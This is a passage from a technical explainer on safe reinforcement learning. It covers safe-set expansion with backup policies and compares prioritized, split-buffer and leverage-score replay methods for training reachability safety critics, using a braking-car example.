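*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* adds a learned backup policy and trains it to raise H. For the car, let the backup set contain all states where it is stopped in front of the wall, and let the original backup policy brake at 1 m/s². With a sufficiently long simulation, the known boundary at 4 m/s is 8 m from the wall. As the learned policy brakes harder, that boundary moves closer:

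| Learned policy's deceleration | Known boundary at 4 m/s |
|---|---|
| Below 1 m/s² | 8.00 m |
| 1.5 m/s² | 5.33 m |
| 1.9 m/s² | 4.21 m |
| 2 m/s² | 4.00 m |

In the first row, a poor learned policy does no harm because the original policy still guarantees safety everywhere beyond 8 m. The filter lets the car enter new territory only after a simulation has found a safe way to stop.

The real system therefore never fails, but the training data can still include failures. At every visited state, the method adds the simulated backup trajectories to the replay buffer, and early versions of the learned policy may crash in those simulations. A real car 9 m from the wall can thus supply simulated data from 3 m away. This depends on an accurate model. If the real brakes are weaker than the model's, the simulations are too optimistic and the safety guarantee no longer holds.

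The experiment used a pendulum with two state variables and began with two backup sets, around the upright and horizontal positions. The task policy's target position lay outside the initial known safe set. After 100 episodes, the safe set had grown to include that position, and the task policy earned more reward than with the original backup policies alone. Training caused no violations with either set of backup policies, while training without a filter caused several. In two dimensions, a grid solver could compute the largest possible safe set for comparison, but the test doesn't show how well the expansion works in larger systems.

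### What safe data show about the far side

Expansion from the inside can prove states safe but can't prove the remaining states unsafe. Suppose the learned policy brakes at 1.5 m/s², so the known boundary at 4 m/s is 5.33 m from the wall. At that speed, full braking would stop the car in time from 4.5 m but not from 3.5 m. The learned policy crashes from both distances, so its simulations don't distinguish them. The known set may stop growing because it has reached the true boundary, but also because the policy has stopped improving, the simulated time is too short, or the task policy never approaches the unexplored states.

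A critic that learns margins can get some information about the boundary from safe runs alone. A car braking fully from 4 m/s stops 1 m short of the wall if it starts 5 m away, and 0.5 m short if it starts 4.5 m away. A straight line through these margins reaches zero at 4 m, correctly locating the boundary. A classifier trained on the same runs couldn't locate it, because every run would be labelled a success.

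Even the straight line can be wrong if conditions change close to the failure set. Suppose the last 5 cm before the wall are covered in ice, where the brakes don't work. Stops from 4.05 m or more are unchanged, because the car never reaches the ice. From 4.03 m the car slides into the wall, although the straight line predicts it will stop 3 cm short.

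## Can prioritized replay make up for rare boundary data?

Prioritized replay can sample rare boundary transitions more often, but it can't add transitions that the buffer lacks. Its standard form also favours the transitions with the largest errors, which often lie far from the boundary.

### How prioritized replay chooses transitions

Ordinary training draws every transition in the replay buffer with the same probability. If ten of 50,000 transitions lie in the boundary band, only about one batch of 256 in 20 contains any of them. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, proposed drawing a transition more often when the critic predicts it badly. They measure this by the temporal-difference error δ, which is the training target minus the critic's current output. For a reachability critic,

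δ = y − Q(x,u)

where y is the right-hand side of the discounted safety Bellman equation, computed from the recorded next state. *CrossSafe* (2026), which develops safety filters that work across different robots, uses the same target. The probability of drawing transition i is

P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α, with p_i = |δ_i| + ε

The small constant ε gives every transition some chance of selection, and α sets how strongly the errors affect that chance. At α = 0, all transitions are equally likely to be selected. Schaul and colleagues use α = 0.6 for this version of the rule.

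Drawing some transitions more often also gives them more influence on the result. To compensate, training multiplies each update by an importance weight

w_i = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

where N is the number of transitions in the buffer. At β = 1 the weights fully offset the extra draws, and at β = 0 they do nothing. Schaul and colleagues raise β from 0.4 to 1 during training.

In one study, prioritized replay improved the scores of a standard learning algorithm on 41 of 49 Atari games. But *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2020) found no benefit from adding it to TD3, a common algorithm for continuous control, on five simulated robots. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, the average score fell from about 6,440 to 5,630. Neither study trained a safety critic, but most safety critics also work with continuous controls,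 so the robot results are probably the better guide.

### Large errors are often far from the boundary

Suppose the buffer contains an interior transition with a target of 3.0 and a critic output of 3.8, and a boundary transition with a target of −0.05 and an output of +0.10. The errors are 0.8 and 0.15 in size. With α = 0.6 and a negligible ε, training draws the interior transition

(0.8 / 0.15)^0.6 ≈ 2.7

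times as often. Correcting it changes no safety decision, whereas correcting the boundary transition changes the critic's verdict from safe to unsafe.

The temporal-difference error can also be small where the critic is badly wrong, because the target depends on the critic's own output at the next state. The earlier critic d − v²/5 gives 0.80 for a car 4 m from the wall at 4 m/s, where the true value is 0. After one step of full braking, it gives 0.76. Ignoring the discount, the temporal-difference error has magnitude 0.04, a twentieth of the true error. Training would draw the interior transition six times as often as this one.

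However, prioritized replay can draw boundary data more often because it is rare. A network's errors on rare data shrink more slowly, so those samples keep a high priority for longer. Schaul and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits after removing 99 per cent of the training images for five of the ten digits. A network trained with prioritized sampling classified new images better than one trained with uniform sampling, and nearly as well as one trained with the rare digits identified in advance and given 100 times the weight. But those images had correct labels from the start, whereas a critic's training targets near the boundary may be wrong.

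### What importance correction undoes

With a squared-error loss, a transition's average influence on the critic is proportional to how often training draws it, times its importance weight, times its error. For the two transitions above:

| Sampling | Draws of the interior transition per boundary draw | Influence of the interior transition relative to the boundary one |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 5.3 |
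| Prioritized, β = 0 | 2.7 | 14.6 |
| Prioritized, β = 0.4 | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| Prioritized, β = 1 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

When errors are smaller near the boundary than elsewhere, full correction gives the boundary transition the same average weight in the updates as uniform sampling, and partial correction gives it less. No value of β in this range therefore raises its weight above the uniform level.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove the general version. With a squared-error loss, prioritized replay has the same average effect as uniform sampling with a loss proportional to

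|δ|^(2 + α − αβ)

At β = 1, the exponent is 2, which gives the ordinary squared error. Training then targets the same solution as under uniform sampling, so a thin boundary band still has little weight in the average loss. Prioritized replay can still make training less noisy, because many small updates from a rare transition are steadier than a few large ones.

Leaving out the importance-sampling correction is risky when outcomes are random. Suppose the road is slippery in places, and the same state and braking action lead to a target of −0.15 nine times in ten and +0.85 otherwise. An ordinary squared-error fit would learn the mean, −0.05. With α = 0.6 and β = 0, the effective loss exponent is 2.6 and the best fit is +0.05. With β = 0.4, the best fit is still +0.02. In both cases, the rare good outcomes lead the critic to label the state safe even though its mean is unsafe. Rare bad outcomes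 would bias the critic the other way. Training can't remove errors caused by chance, so these transitions keep their high priority however often they are replayed.

In a deterministic system, the same state and action always lead to the same next state, so oversampling can't bias a critic that can fit all its targets. If the critic can't fit them all, oversampling only affects where the errors occur, and a designer may well want fewer of them at the boundary.

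Fujimoto and colleagues also propose a corrected method that uses the priority max(|δ|^α, 1) and a loss that grows more slowly for large errors. It raised the humanoid's score to about 7,860. Uniform sampling with a matching loss did about as well, at 8,270, so the improvement on this task came from the loss rather than the choice of transitions. For a critic that measures its margin in metres, the corrected priority would draw all transitions with errors below 1 m equally often. This would remove the preference for the interior transition in the example, but boundary data would be as rare in the batches as in the buffer.

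### Priorities that favour the boundary

A more direct approach gives priority to transitions with values close to zero. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* does this by weighting each sample by

w(x) = 1 / (|V(x)| + ε_w)

With ε_w = 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, a transition with an output of 0.10 has a weight of 5, while one with an output of 3.8 has a weight of 0.26. The boundary transition in the example has 3.7 times the influence of the interior one, although its error is much smaller. The complete method reached the goal more often than the baselines and kept larger safety margins. But it also includes a new safety margin and a different way of training the driving policy, so the weighting's contribution can't be determined from those comparisons.

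The weights depend on the critic's own output, so they have the same main weakness as the boundary buffer of freely chosen states. For a car 3 m from the wall at 4 m/s, the straight-line critic from earlier gives +1.17, but the true value is −1. That state would get a weight of 0.79, less than a sixth of the weight at an output of 0.10. Weighting also doesn't change how often boundary transitions appear. If only one batch in 20 contains one, a large weight produces an occasional large update. Drawing the transition more often with a smaller weight would make the updates steadier.

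A priority could also depend on sign disagreement. As an untested illustration, suppose we add 1 to a transition's priority whenever its target and the critic's output have opposite signs. The boundary transition in the example then has a priority of 1.15, compared with 0.8 for the interior one, and training draws it about 1.2 times as often. This bonus ignores harmless interior errors, but it detects a false safe state only after the target has become negative. For the critic d − v²/5 at 4 m/s, transitions with full braking show a sign disagreement only in the same 4 cm strip where a counterexample search finds violations.

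### Separate buffers for safe and unsafe transitions

All these rules sample only from transitions still in the buffer, so they can't recover early crashes that newer data have replaced. Ganai and colleagues list catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data, as one obstacle to safety guarantees for learned critics.

To prevent this, Ju and colleagues use the separate safe and unsafe buffers mentioned earlier. Their critic for a simulated four-legged robot predicts whether the robot will keep going without a fall or other failure for the next H control steps. The procedure has three steps:

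1. Label each recorded state 1 if no failure follows within H steps, and 0 otherwise.
2. Store the states labelled 1 in the safe buffer and those labelled 0 in the unsafe buffer.
3. Build every batch from both buffers in a fixed ratio, with 20 per cent from the safe buffer and 80 per cent from the unsafe one.

New safe data can't displace old failures from the unsafe buffer. If the robot stops falling, four fifths of each batch still consists of states that led to failures. Schaul and colleagues mention an earlier scheme for text-based games that also stored experiences with positive and negative rewards separately.

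How well the split preserves boundary data depends on H. A car that coasts into the wall at 4 m/s crosses the boundary 20 steps before the crash. With H = 25 the boundary state goes into the unsafe buffer, but with H = 5 the buffer receives only states from which no policy could have stopped the car. At 6 m/s the car crosses the boundary 30 steps before the crash, so even H = 25 misses the crossing. Ju and colleagues also multiply an unsafe state's weight by 0.95 for each step between it and the failure, because the state is less certain to have caused a distant failure. A boundary state 20 steps before a crash therefore gets 36 per cent of the crash state's weight.

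Near misses don't get this protection. If a car brakes fully from the boundary and stops just short of the wall, its transitions are labeled safe and stored in the large safe buffer, where newer data can replace them. A third buffer for runs whose lowest margin is small but positive would preserve these transitions for a reachability critic.

Ju and colleagues' critic is not a Hamilton-Jacobi critic, because its labels cover a fixed period and describe whatever policy was running. A car 8 m from the wall at 6 m/s has a true value of −1, but with full braking it hits the wall only after 2 seconds. With H = 25, which is 1.25 seconds for the car, this state would be labeled safe.

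In the experiments, a filter based on the critic adjusted the walking policy's actions. The robot had trained on flat ground, and the tests added uneven terrain, stronger pushes and random errors in its actions. The filtered policy generally succeeded more often than the same type of policy without a filter or with a learned control barrier function. A horizon of 25 time steps (half a second) was the best compromise, because the filter reacted too late with shorter horizons and was too cautious with 50 steps.

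They also compared the critic with a predictor based on SafeFall, an earlier method for walking robots:

| Measure | Terrain | Ju and colleagues | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes predicted as safe | Flat | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Unsafe episodes predicted as safe | Uneven | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes predicted as unsafe | Flat | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Safe episodes predicted as unsafe | Uneven | 6.1% | 1.3% |
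| Average warning before a failure | Flat | 30 steps | 12 steps |
| Average warning before a failure | Uneven | 25 steps | 17 steps |

The critic missed fewer failures and warned earlier, but it raised more false alarms. The error rates need some caution because they conflict with the reported accuracy on flat ground, which is only 62 per cent for both methods. A critic that misclassified 8.0 per cent of unsafe episodes and 7.4 per cent of safe ones would be at least 92 per cent accurate, so these figures can't all come from the same predictions.

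The experiments also don't show how much the separate buffers helped. The two predictors differ in their labels too, and Ju and colleagues combine five networks and rely on the more pessimistic ones. They don't test their critic with a single buffer.

The fixed ratio can explain some of the false alarms. Suppose 2 per cent of all recorded states are labelled unsafe, and the robot falls from one particular state 5 per cent of the time. Taking 80 per cent of each batch from the unsafe buffer multiplies the unsafe examples by 40 and the safe ones by about 0.2. If we ignore the time-based weights, the best-fitting classifier would then output a 91 per cent chance of falling from that state. This is the bias from uncorrected oversampling again, but here it makes the critic more cautious. A designer who knows the ratios can convert the output back to 5 per cent.

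### Replaying unusual states

Coverage-based replay gives priority to states that are unusual in the buffer, so errors in the critic can't mislead it. Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores*, measure how far each transition lies from the average of the stored data. In the simplest version, they standardise each state variable to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then pick the variable with the heaviest tails, meaning the most extreme values relative to its spread. If z_i is that variable's standardised value for transition i, the probability of drawing the transition is

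P(i) = (1 − b)/N + b × z_i² / Σ_k z_k²

A share b of each batch, usually one half, comes from the unusual transitions, and the rest is sampled uniformly. Saxena and Scheinker leave out the importance weights because full correction made training match uniform sampling.

Suppose 95 per cent of the braking car's recorded speeds cluster around 1 m/s and 5 per cent around 4 m/s, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. Their formula raises the share of fast states in each batch from 5 to 33 per cent. If the distances in the fast states are spread evenly up to 10 m, only about 2 per cent are in the boundary band, so fast boundary states rise from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent of the batch. That is a useful gain, but in most of the extra draws the car is far from the wall or already certain to crash.

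A state does not get a high score just because it is rare. Saxena and Scheinker show that with b = 0.5, a rare group five standard deviations from the common one appears at most 13.5 times as often as under uniform sampling, however rare it is. Prioritization barely increases how often boundary states are sampled if they look like ordinary driving.

Their first experiment used a grid of cells in which an agent has to reach a goal in the main room. Only 5 per cent of the 40,000 recorded transitions came from a second room and the corridor leading to it. The table shows averages over 20 training runs, with errors measured against the exact values:

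| Sampling | Success from the rare region | Value error, rare region | Value error, main room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 88.2% | 3.33 | 0.31 |
| Prioritized by error | 88.8% | 2.71 | 0.26 |
| Leverage scores, b = 0.5 | 94.1% | 2.42 | 0.36 |
| Half from the most unusual tenth | 97.8% | 1.63 | 0.57 |
| Half from the rare region, using its known location | 98.7% | 1.06 | 0.72 |

Replaying unusual states helped much more than prioritizing by error. It also made the critic less accurate in the main room, because a small network has to divide its capacity. This can be worthwhile for a safety critic, as long as the larger errors there don't change the sign of its values.

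The method worked less well when no single variable identified the rare cases. In the second experiment, a simulated arm had to push a disk to a goal, and in 35 of 985 recorded episodes it had to go around an obstacle. The disk and goal positions looked ordinary on their own, and only their arrangement relative to the obstacle was unusual. The arm succeeded in 49 per cent of these cases with uniform sampling, 51 per cent with prioritization by error, and 44 or 51 per cent with leverage scores, depending on b.

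Saxena and Scheinker then cut the recordings into windows of 24 steps and described each by the goal's position, its offset from the disk and the distance between them. Drawing half of each batch from the most unusual tenth of the windows raised success to 69 per cent, close to the 74 per cent achieved with labels for the rare episodes.

The boundary of a safe set also depends on how variables combine. A distance of 4 m and a speed of 4 m/s are each ordinary, but together they put the car on the boundary. A designer would therefore need to score features that combine them, such as the time to impact at the current speed. These experiments trained goal-reaching policies, and it is not yet known whether the method also makes the sign of a safety critic more accurate.

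### What replay cannot add

If half of every 256-transition batch came from the same ten boundary transitions, each would appear about 13 times per batch. The critic would soon fit them closely, but if all ten came from cars at 2 m/s, it would still have to extrapolate to find the boundary at 6 m/s. Replay also can't supply transitions for actions that were never taken. New data have to come from further driving or from restarting the system in stored states.

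Prioritized replay is most useful when the buffer already contains varied boundary transitions that training has neglected. Even then, error-based priorities can be out of date, because training recalculates a transition's priority only when replaying it. Suppose a boundary transition has a stored error of 0.01, and training then corrects the value of its next state, raising the real error to 0.4. If the other transitions have errors of about 0.2, the boundary transition will next be drawn after around 1,200 updates, compared with 195 under uniform sampling. Schaul and colleagues suggest raising the priority of the preceding transition whenever a large correction occurs. A designer can also recalculate every priority periodically, which for a buffer of 50,000 takes about 200 batches of critic evaluations and no new driving.
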